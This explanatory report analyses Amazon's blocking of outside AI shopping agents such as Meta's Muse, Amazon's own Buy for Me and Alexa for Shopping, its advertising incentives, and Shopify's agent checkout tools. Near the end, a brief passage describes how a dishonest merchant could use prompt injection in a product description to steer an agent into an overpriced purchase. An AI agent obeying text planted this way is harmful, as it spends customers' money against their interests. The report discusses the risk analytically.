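| Warning text | Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates the Conditions of Use | Apparently the same sentence, known from Turkish and Chinese reports |
| Earlier contact from Amazon | Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse | **Unknown** |
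| Amazon's stated reasons | No notice, no identification, stored credentials | **Unknown**, apart from the rule in the warning |
| Company's response | Meta declined to remove the store | Musk told a user to shop elsewhere and floated a rival store; any reply to Amazon is **unknown** |
| Whether browsing stopped too | Unclear | **Unknown**; reports conflict |

The word "continued" was accurate in the warning about Muse, because Amazon had already asked Meta to keep the agent away. The warning about Grok Bot a few weeks later used the same sentence, probably as stock text, so the word is hardly any evidence that Amazon had also contacted SpaceX.

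It is harder to explain why Amazon blocked Muse 12 days after its launch, when the first known complaint about Grok Bot came 65 days after that product's launch. Amazon may have paid less attention to Grok Bot because it was expensive and SpaceX had advertised it for office work. Or Amazon may have improved its detection to deal with Muse and then caught other agents with it. Muse and Grok Bot both normally browse from machines in the cloud, so they may look alike to an online store. The complaints about Instinct's agent on 2 October and OpenAI's Dots on 15 October would fit this explanation. If it is right, Amazon did not need to make a separate decision about Grok Bot. But this is a guess, and Amazon may have acted against each agent individually.

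Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse apply to Grok Bot to different degrees. The complaint about identification would apply if Grok Bot's browser sends no label, which is unknown. On credentials, Meta and SpaceX both say their software fills in passwords without showing them to the model. But Meta says Muse can't see payment methods, whereas Grok Bot's model can read a card saved in its Vault. By the companies' own accounts, Amazon would have more reason to worry about cards with Grok Bot than with Muse.

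The Muse case also makes it less likely that Musk's promise to cover mistakes would have helped Grok Bot with Amazon. Amazon blocked Muse even though Meta had launched it with Link's purchase protections, which cover damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. Link's scheme had a named company, Cover Genius, to assess claims, which is more than Musk offered in his post. The exact cover is uncertain, because PPC Land found that Link's help page listed the limits in pounds, between £250 and £1,000 per claim, although Muse was available only in the United States.

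### Muse's access to Amazon in December 2026

Muse probably still couldn't shop on Amazon in early December 2026. There seem to be no reports that Amazon had lifted the block, that Meta had agreed to remove the store from Muse, or that the talks Jassy mentioned in November had produced a deal.

If Amazon and Meta reach an agreement, it may not restore the access that Muse lost. Muse can already buy from Shopify stores without filling in their web forms, and Amazon could offer Meta something similar. Amazon would then know which purchases came from Muse and could choose what the agent could see and buy.

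## Amazon's own shopping agents and its advertising business

Customers who can't send Muse or Grok Bot to Amazon can use Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Amazon's Buy for Me feature also uses AI to buy things from other companies' stores, some of which never agreed to it. Both products keep customers on Amazon's site, where Amazon sells advertising. Several reporters and analysts think this explains the blocks on outside agents at least as well as Amazon's stated concerns do.

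### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Amazon launched Rufus, a shopping chatbot that answered questions, compared products and summarised reviews, in 2024. Amazon later let it fill a cart, reorder past purchases and buy a product once its price fell to a level the customer had set. More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, according to Amazon.

On 13 May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which can also draw on a customer's conversations with the voice assistant Alexa+. MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* reports that the new assistant still uses some of Rufus's technology. Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but Alexa for Shopping answers in the main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). US customers can use it for free without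 a Prime membership.

The assistant can make some purchases on its own. With Auto Buy, a customer can set a target price, such as $20 for a water-jug filter, and the assistant orders the item when the price drops that far. Scheduled Actions can add pet food to the cart every month, but the customer still has to check out, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Amazon evidently accepts software spending a customer's money without a final click, provided the software is Amazon's own.

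Jassy told analysts in October that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). That figure must include people who used Rufus, because Alexa for Shopping launched only in May and only in the United States, which has fewer than 400 million people. Jassy also said that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order. This doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more, since shoppers have more reason to ask for help with an expensive purchase, such as a laptop, than with soap.

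### How Shop Direct and Buy for Me work

Amazon launched Shop Direct, which shows other stores' products in its search results, in February 2025, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Program* (2026). It began testing Buy for Me that April. Suppose a customer searches for a brand of filter that nobody sells on Amazon:

1. Amazon shows the filter with a "Shop Direct" label and the merchant's name. The details may come from a product feed, a file of items, prices and stock that the merchant supplies through a company such as Feedonomics or Salsify. Amazon's software has also generated listings without the merchant's involvement.
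2. The customer can tap "Shop Direct" and buy the filter on the merchant's website. Some products also have a "Buy for Me" button.
3. A customer who taps "Buy for Me" sees an Amazon checkout page and confirms the address, taxes, shipping fee and payment method.
4. Amazon's AI goes to the merchant's website and places the order with the customer's own card and address. Amazon doesn't buy the filter and resell it.
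5. The merchant receives the customer's name and address, ships the filter and handles any return, exchange or complaint. The customer can track the order in the Amazon app.

Amazon forwards messages through a relay address, so the merchant doesn't get the customer's personal email address, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon's Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard*. In June 2025 Amazon told Wright (2025) that it took no commission on these purchases, "at least right now". It is unclear whether that has changed.

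In March 2026, Amazon gave the size of Shop Direct as over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, with Buy for Me available on tens of millions of the products. By November the total was "hundreds of millions" of products and merchants could connect their catalogues themselves, according to Thompson (2026), in *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping*. The terms reportedly give Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use and adapt the catalogue data. (The site that published the article labels it as generated, so these November details deserve some caution.)

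### Merchants who never signed up

Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, noticed a flurry of orders from email addresses made up of random characters followed by "buyforme.amazon". Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reported on 6 January that Amazon had copied Burzio's product listings and was placing orders for its own customers. Burzio didn't mind at first, because the orders brought in customers. Then people started complaining, and it turned out that Amazon's listings didn't always match the products.

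字母榜, summarising the same investigation, reports that Amazon listed a stationery shop's small stress ball as a large version that the shop, presumably Burzio's, didn't sell. Merchants handle returns under Buy for Me, so customers asked the shop for refunds, and the owner had to explain that the mistake was Amazon's.

Modern Retail (2026) spoke to a merchant named Chua, who received Buy for Me orders through her Shopify account, and to four others who were upset that Amazon had listed their products without permission. Chua emailed Amazon to opt out, and her products have since been taken down.

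Amazon replied that merchants can opt out at any time and that the programmes help independent businesses reach new customers. It also says it checks prices and stock before a Buy for Me listing goes live and doesn't use AI to generate product images. Those checks could easily miss the stress ball error, because a listing with the right price and a real photograph can still show the wrong size.

Nobody has published how many merchants were listed without their consent, but the number is probably large. Amazon gave the 400,000 figure in the same post where it announced that it would accept third-party product feeds, so most of those merchants can't have joined through one. Amazon says some had asked to take part, but it seems unlikely that hundreds of thousands had.

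### Whether Amazon follows its own rules

字母榜 accuses Amazon of a double standard because it requires other companies' agents to get permission before shopping on Amazon, while its own agent shops on other merchants' sites until they opt out. The accusation is partly fair.

The criticism of Amazon is fairest on the question of advance notice. Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would enter its store, but Burzio learned about Buy for Me only when orders arrived. Amazon's Conditions of Use also forbid visitors to collect and use its listings, yet Amazon collected and used Burzio's.

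Amazon's labelling rule is meant to let it recognise an outside agent from the first page request, but the evidence on whether Amazon's own agent identifies itself that early is incomplete. The only sign of the agent in the merchants' accounts is the email address, which a shop sees once the order arrives. That is more than Muse appears to have offered, but it comes too late for a shop that wants to refuse the visit, and Burzio didn't know at first what the address meant. Amazon's agent may also label its requests. A merchant could check the server logs for the minutes before a "buyforme.amazon" order, but no one seems to have published such a check.

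The charge is weaker on consent than 字母榜 suggests. Amazon asks agents to respect a store's decision, but its Conditions don't require them to get permission in advance, so its written policy, at least, is also opt-out. Amazon removed Chua's products when she objected, whereas Meta refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

However, Amazon's comparisons with delivery apps and travel agencies imply that a business should agree first, and Buy for Me doesn't meet that standard. A small shop is also much less able to object than Amazon, which has staff and software to detect unwanted agents.

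Buy for Me avoids one of the problems Amazon raised about Muse. The relay addresses suggest that Amazon's agent checks out as a guest, so it would not need the customer's password for the other store.

### How agents threaten Amazon's advertising

Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, nearly 10% of its revenue. The total includes display and video advertising, so shopping agents threaten only part of it. The most exposed part is sponsored listings, which are products that sellers pay to promote in search results.

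A seller sets a daily budget and the most it will pay for a click. When a shopper searches, Amazon ranks the competing ads by a mix of bid and relevance, meaning how likely the shopper is to find the ad useful. Amazon (2026) says that about 92% of the ads it places are not from the highest bidder. The seller pays only if the shopper clicks, and a form of second-price auction sets the price. In the simplest version, the winner pays just enough to beat the next ad in the ranking. If two equally relevant ads have bids of $1.50 and $0.99, the winner pays about $1. On 31 August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon, accusing it of misleading advertisers about its pricing and auction. Amazon denies the accusation and published this account in response to the lawsuit.

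An agent that goes straight from a product to the checkout never clicks a sponsored listing, which might cost Amazon ad revenue. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people want a water-jug filter. If they all search Amazon themselves, 200 click an ad, earning Amazon $1 each, and 100 buy a filter, earning it $3 each. If 200 of the 1,000 instead use agents that buy at the same rate but don't click ads, Amazon's ad revenue falls from $200 to $160, while its earnings from sales stay at $300.

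| What happens | Advertising | Sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 shop in person | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| Amazon admits the 200 agents | $160 | $300 | $460 |
| Amazon blocks them; 150 of the 200 people return in person | $190 | $285 | $475 |
| Amazon blocks them; 100 return in person | $180 | $270 | $450 |

With these numbers, Amazon gains from blocking if more than 120 of the 200 people come back and shop for themselves. If fewer return, it loses more in sales than it keeps in advertising revenue. This is the risk behind Paul Graham's argument that banning agents could help Amazon's competitors. The example leaves out delivery costs, Prime subscriptions and other items people add to their carts, so the threshold of 120 is only illustrative.

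In the example, admitting the agents costs Amazon $40 in advertising revenue on 20 orders, so an agent company could make up the difference by paying it $2 per order. Jassy has asked for a fair "exchange of value" without saying what that means, and such a fee is one obvious candidate.

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that agents could account for 10% to 20% of US online spending by 2030, or $190 billion to $385 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). The share of shoppers in the example is at the top of that range.

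Outside shopping agents have probably had little effect on Amazon's advertising revenue so far. That revenue grew by 11% in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had forecast, but Jassy said outside agents weren't the cause. His claim is easy to believe about Muse, which had access to Amazon for less than two weeks of the quarter. If Amazon is trying to protect its advertising business, it is mostly protecting future revenue.

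Advertising also depends on people starting their search at Amazon. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 November that shopping agents could challenge Amazon's position as a first stop for shoppers, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Positions Alexa for Shopping to Counter Third-Party Agents* (2026). Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers sell through AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door", not "the back end of the internet".

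Buy for Me fits this explanation well. The feature gives people a reason to search on Amazon even for things it doesn't sell, and they can see ads while they do. Amazon takes no commission for arranging these purchases at other stores, which would be odd if it cared only about its cut of each sale. Amazon has also been bringing advertising into its assistants. In June 2026 it introduced Alexa+ Agentic Ads, which let people order a pizza or buy concert tickets from an ad during a conversation, and Alexa for Shopping now supports sponsored products too, 字母榜 reports.

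### Jassy's case against outside agents

Jassy's public explanation has been about quality. In October 2025 he criticised outside agents for making errors and for having no personalisation or shopping history (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). In February 2026 he repeated most of this and said agents also got many product details wrong (Retail Brew, 2026). He conceded that they were "pretty good at aggregating selection", but thought retailers were better at that and at offering low prices, delivering quickly and earning customers' trust. By October 2026 he was complaining that shopping through an agent was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly".

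The complaint about accuracy applies less to agents that use Amazon's own checkout than to chatbots that answer from an old copy of a page. An agent signed in to a customer's account could look up past orders, so agents lack shopping history partly because Amazon keeps them out.

Inconvenience is also a strange reason for a ban, because customers can stop using an agent that wastes their time. Jassy said that few people shop this way yet, and Meta's figures are consistent with that. According to Herrera, more than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, and more than a quarter of its users were shopping with it, spending an average of over $200 a purchase. That suggests around 2.5 million shoppers, far fewer than the 400 million that Amazon claims for its assistant.

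In November Jassy also predicted that people will use agents mainly through the retailers they already like, IT之家 reported. His example was a customer who tells the app to buy their usual deodorant, which it can do because it already has their past orders, address and payment details. This is a good argument for Alexa for Shopping, but it doesn't explain why a customer who prefers Muse shouldn't be able to use Muse. Jassy's answer was that each retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with agents, which would apply even if the agents worked perfectly.

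### Security or advertising?

Amazon could be worried about both its customers' passwords and its advertising. Either worry would explain the block on Muse, so the block can't show which matters more. A better test would be how Amazon treats an agent that identifies itself, has passed an outside security audit and gets prices right, but skips the ads. If Amazon allowed it, the company's stated reasons would look sincere. If Amazon still refused, or allowed it only in return for money or ad placements, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. Amazon could also publish how often agents' orders end in returns, disputed charges or stolen accounts, compared with orders that people place themselves, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

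Amazon added robots.txt rules in 2025 against ChatGPT bots that identify themselves, so it doesn't accept every bot that does so. Those bots only read pages, though, and Amazon might have a different policy for shopping agents that identify themselves. Home Depot's chief information officer told Business Insider that the company would accept shopping agents in its online store but wanted them to identify themselves before they started shopping.

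Amazon also lets an outside AI work with sensitive data when no shopper is involved. *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes a Claude plugin for merchants. A merchant managing stock isn't looking at ads, so the plugin doesn't reduce Amazon's advertising revenue. But Amazon also designed the connection and controls what Claude can reach through it, which would matter just as much to a company worried about security.

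The most informative evidence comes from Amazon's talks with Meta. On 25 November, Herrera reported that the companies had met several times about connecting Muse to Amazon's store and that the two main issues were advertising and search results. People familiar with the talks said Amazon was worried about losing advertising revenue, about the quality of Muse's results, and about a weaker relationship with its customers. The worry about quality is close to Jassy's public complaint, but the other two are commercial, and Herrera doesn't mention passwords among the main issues. The sources are unnamed, and the companies may have settled the security questions early because they were easier. Even so, the report makes it hard to believe that Amazon is keeping Muse out only for its customers' safety.

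By then, Jassy had been talking about partnerships for more than a year. In January 2026 he told The Information that Amazon was looking for ways to work with other companies' chatbots. The deal with Meta would probably need the approval of both chief executives, and neither company would comment on the talks. By early December there was no sign that Amazon had agreed to let any outside agent shop in its store.

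## Shopify's opening of its stores to AI agents

Shopify, whose software runs online stores for independent merchants, has been much more welcoming to outside agents than Amazon. On 13 October 2026, two days before Grok Bot's users reported the block, it began letting agents fill carts and pay through Shop MCP, a service that uses the Model Context Protocol to link AI models to outside tools. Shopify says the service covers more than a billion products, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. Signed-in customers can pay with Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet.

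### What was new in October

An earlier version of Shop MCP did much less. In August, Shopify's *Shop MCP* described a single search tool that returned up to 30 products with links, and customers had to finish the purchase on the merchant's site. Shopify says many gave up at that point. Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* reports 17 tools in the October version, including ones for checking stock, taking payment and tracking orders.

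In March 2026, Shopify made eligible merchants' products discoverable by default in ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI products, according to Charle Agency's *Shopify MCP explained*. In August it added WebMCP to its storefronts. WebMCP lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent in the visitor's browser, so the agent doesn't have to find the right buttons. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that on 28 September Shopify extended these tools to the checkout, where an agent can place the order once the buyer confirms it.

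The September change is probably the one 财联社 credited to Spotify, because it applied to all of Shopify's stores, whereas Shop MCP couldn't take orders until October.

Shopify also announced an integration with Meta's Muse in September. On 16 September, Ehsan (2026) noted in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites* that nobody had disclosed the terms, and thought they would determine whether merchants gained from the arrangement or slowly lost power. By 20 September, Amazon was blocking Muse. Shop MCP now lets other agents sell from Shopify's catalogue without a deal like Meta's.

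### One purchase through Shop MCP

Suppose the customer with the water jug sends an agent to Shopify's stores for a filter under $30. Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent* describes the main steps:

1. The agent searches the catalogue. It needs no API key (a code that identifies a developer's software), and the customer doesn't have to sign in.
2. The agent puts a filter in a cart and creates a checkout. If the customer also wants a jug from another merchant, that needs a separate checkout.
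3. A customer who hasn't signed in to Shop, Shopify's account for shoppers, reviews the order and pays on the merchant's own page. A signed-in customer can stay in the chat, where they confirm the total and choose a payment method.
4. For the signed-in customer, the agent then completes the checkout. It has to keep asking whether the payment went through, because Shop MCP doesn't yet send notifications, Radar Digital reports.
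5. The order appears in the merchant's dashboard among its other sales. The merchant is the legal seller and ships the filter.

The agent never needs a password for the merchant's store, and it doesn't have to imitate a person filling in a form.

### Where the agent identifies itself

An agent can search without saying much about itself, but Shopify asks for more as it gets closer to payment. The rules are clearest for agents that connect to stores directly through Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* sorts these agents into three groups:

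| How the agent identifies itself | Search and cart | Open a checkout | Place the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes | No | No |
| Cryptographic signature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token issued by Shopify | Yes | Yes | Only with Shopify's permission |

A signature or token is much harder to fake than the label Amazon requires in the user agent string. Shopify is less strict about browsing, though. Amazon's Conditions require the label on every request, while Shopify mostly slows anonymous bots down. It sets its strictest limits for bots that don't sign their requests, according to its *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth*.

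An agent with a token must also send the customer's IP address with each request to a store. Shopify won't substitute the address of the agent's server, and a scheduled job with no customer present fails. The requirement gives the store some information about the customer even when the agent runs in a data centre.

Developers using Shop MCP avoid most of this because they need neither a key nor their own UCP profile. Shopify can presumably identify the agent from the customer's sign-in, but it is less clear whether the merchant can too.

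### Who holds the card

Agents that use UCP directly can pay through Shop Pay without receiving the full card number. Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification* explains that the agent pays with a token or a reference to a saved card. The agent may see the card's brand, last four digits, expiry date and bank, which aren't enough to use the card elsewhere. This is safer than Grok Bot's Vault, where the model can read the full number.

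One kind of token works for a single checkout. Before the merchant charges the customer, Shop Pay compares the currency, delivery address, total and payment method with what the customer confirmed, and refuses the payment if they don't match. The payment should therefore fail if someone tricks the agent into changing the address after the customer approves the order.

Shop MCP also works at stores outside Shopify, but there the agent receives card details. Once the customer authorises the purchase in the Shop app, the agent gets a single-use card to enter at the store's checkout. That wouldn't help Grok Bot on Amazon, because Amazon is blocking the agent itself, however it pays.

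Someone who took over an agent connected to Shop could learn a lot about the customer without seeing their card details. Through the Shop skill, an earlier connection for personal agents, the agent could see the customer's name, email, phone number, delivery address and orders. Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* explains that those orders can come from any store that emails receipts to the address linked to Shop.

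### What a merchant can refuse

Merchants have less control than Amazon does, because Shopify has agreed to most of this on their behalf. Eligible products are in the catalogue by default. The September checkout tools were also on by default, and News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026) found no documented way to switch them off. Stores built with Hydrogen, Shopify's framework for custom storefronts, are a partial exception. They can disable the browser tools that agents use to search and fill a cart, according to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*.

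Merchants can't let an agent place orders directly unless Shopify has approved it. In Peter_Amadon's *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, several start-ups asked how their agents could place orders directly through UCP. A Shopify employee replied that the company grants this permission case by case and has no public application process. The merchant's shop must also have the agent's sales channel enabled, which is possible only for approved agents. Other agents have to send the customer to the merchant's checkout page.

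Shop MCP removes the need for individual agreements, as Radar Digital says, but only for agents that accept Shopify's sign-in and wallet. A company that wants to manage customers' identities and complete purchases itself still needs Shopify's permission. Like Amazon, Shopify is controlling access, but an agent it turns down can still prepare the order.

### How far this answers Amazon's objections

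When Amazon blocked Muse, it complained about notice, identification and stored credentials. Shop MCP largely solves the credentials problem, because the agent doesn't need a store password or, at Shopify's stores, a card number. It also partly addresses identification. Notice isn't a problem for Shopify, because agents use an interface that it built for them.

Amazon wants each business to decide whether to take part. Shopify has decided, but many of its merchants probably never did, a weakness shared by Amazon's own Buy for Me. Shopify's merchants at least have a contract with it. Agents also get product details from Shopify's own catalogue, so a mix-up like the one over the stress ball should be less likely.

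Shop MCP does much less to prevent wrong purchases. The customer has to approve a total and a payment method, but a total of $24 doesn't show whether the filter fits the jug. Someone who doesn't read the product details could approve the wrong filter.

Prompt injection is also still possible. A dishonest merchant could use a product description to steer the agent towards an overpriced filter. Shop Pay's checks wouldn't catch this, because the customer would have confirmed the order and its price.

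The risk is greater if the customer doesn't review the order first, because the customer is the person most likely to notice a bad purchase. With the Shop skill, customers could set a weekly, monthly or total budget and let the agent spend within it without asking, which limits the loss but skips that review. The Shop Pay specification also allows monthly budgets for direct connections. It is unclear whether Shop MCP supports budgets, as Shopify's guide describes only purchases that the customer confirms.

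In its terms for the Shop skill, Shopify makes customers responsible for what their agents buy and warns that an attempt to dispute a purchase might fail. The agent also accepts the store's return policy on the customer's behalf. Shopify suggests that customers tell the agent not to buy from stores that refuse returns, which is sensible but depends on the agent following the instruction. The terms date from June and may not all apply to Shop MCP. Musk's pledge to cover Grok Bot's mistakes is more generous, if SpaceX honours it, and could matter more at a Shopify store than on Amazon, where the bot can't order at all.

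### Why Shopify welcomes agents

Shopify charges merchants for its software and earns more when they sell more, mostly by processing their payments. If an agent buys the filter, Shopify earns about as much as if the customer had visited the store. Amazon also sells placement in its search results, which an agent can skip. 字母榜 gives much the same explanation for the difference, and adds that Amazon can't stop other merchants from opening their stores to agents. Paul Graham's prediction that a ban would help Amazon's rivals depends on some stores being open to agents.

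Like Amazon, Shopify sells placement. It shares the proceeds with agent developers by offering them a commission on sales from promoted products, and Shopify's *Checkout MCP* explains how to pass on the product codes that earn it. Shop MCP also uses Shopify's own product ranking, and developers who want a different one have to use other tools. The commission gives developers a reason to favour a promoted product over a better one, which customers may like no more than Amazon's sponsored listings.

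Shopify also argues that agents work better with tools made for them. In Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026), the engineer Yoav Weiss compares WebMCP's browser tools with ordinary browser automation. Each checkout took 10.3 seconds with the tools and 27.4 with automation, and the tools cost 58% less. The tools succeeded in all 60 attempts, while automation succeeded in 56. The gain in speed is large, but the difference in reliability could be due to chance. If both methods were equally reliable, all four failures would fall on the automation side about 6% of the time. The test was of WebMCP, so it doesn't show how well Shop MCP works.

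### Whether Grok Bot can use it

Grok Bot can probably shop through Shop MCP. Cursor says the agent uses MCP where it can, SpaceXAI lists Shop Pay among its wallets, and Shopify has opened the service to compatible agents. But Shopify's guide doesn't mention Grok Bot, and it is unclear whether SpaceX has connected the agent to the service. One of the June rules might also be an obstacle, because it bars services that access a customer's Shop account unless the customer is actively directing the agent "on their own device", and Grok Bot works in Cursor's cloud. The rule was written for the Shop skill, though, and a customer giving instructions from a phone might satisfy it anyway.

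Grok Bot could also order from Shopify stores through its ordinary browser. CartAI, which sells checkout software for agents, wrote in the forum thread that it was already completing Shopify orders this way. Musk's advice to shop elsewhere is therefore practical for anything a Shopify merchant sells.

It is hard to tell how much agents buy from these stores. According to Charle Agency, Shopify reported in autumn 2025 that orders attributed to AI had grown elevenfold since January, but the figure has no starting number and presumably includes orders from people who followed a chatbot's link and checked out themselves. Shopify (2026) also says AI searches that use its catalogue lead to purchases at twice the rate of searches that use scraped data, but it doesn't give the rates, and neither figure counts orders that agents placed.

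Giving agents access to stores doesn't guarantee sales. OpenAI's earlier attempt, Instant Checkout, let people buy inside ChatGPT. It launched in September 2025, and OpenAI withdrew it in early March 2026. eCommerce Fastlane's *Shopify MCP In 2026* cites a Forrester analyst's count of about thirty Shopify merchants using it that February, and a report by The Information that put the number closer to a dozen. Instant Checkout never supported carts with several items or handled sales tax. Shop MCP uses merchants' existing checkouts, so it should avoid some of these problems, but customers still have to want an agent to shop for them.
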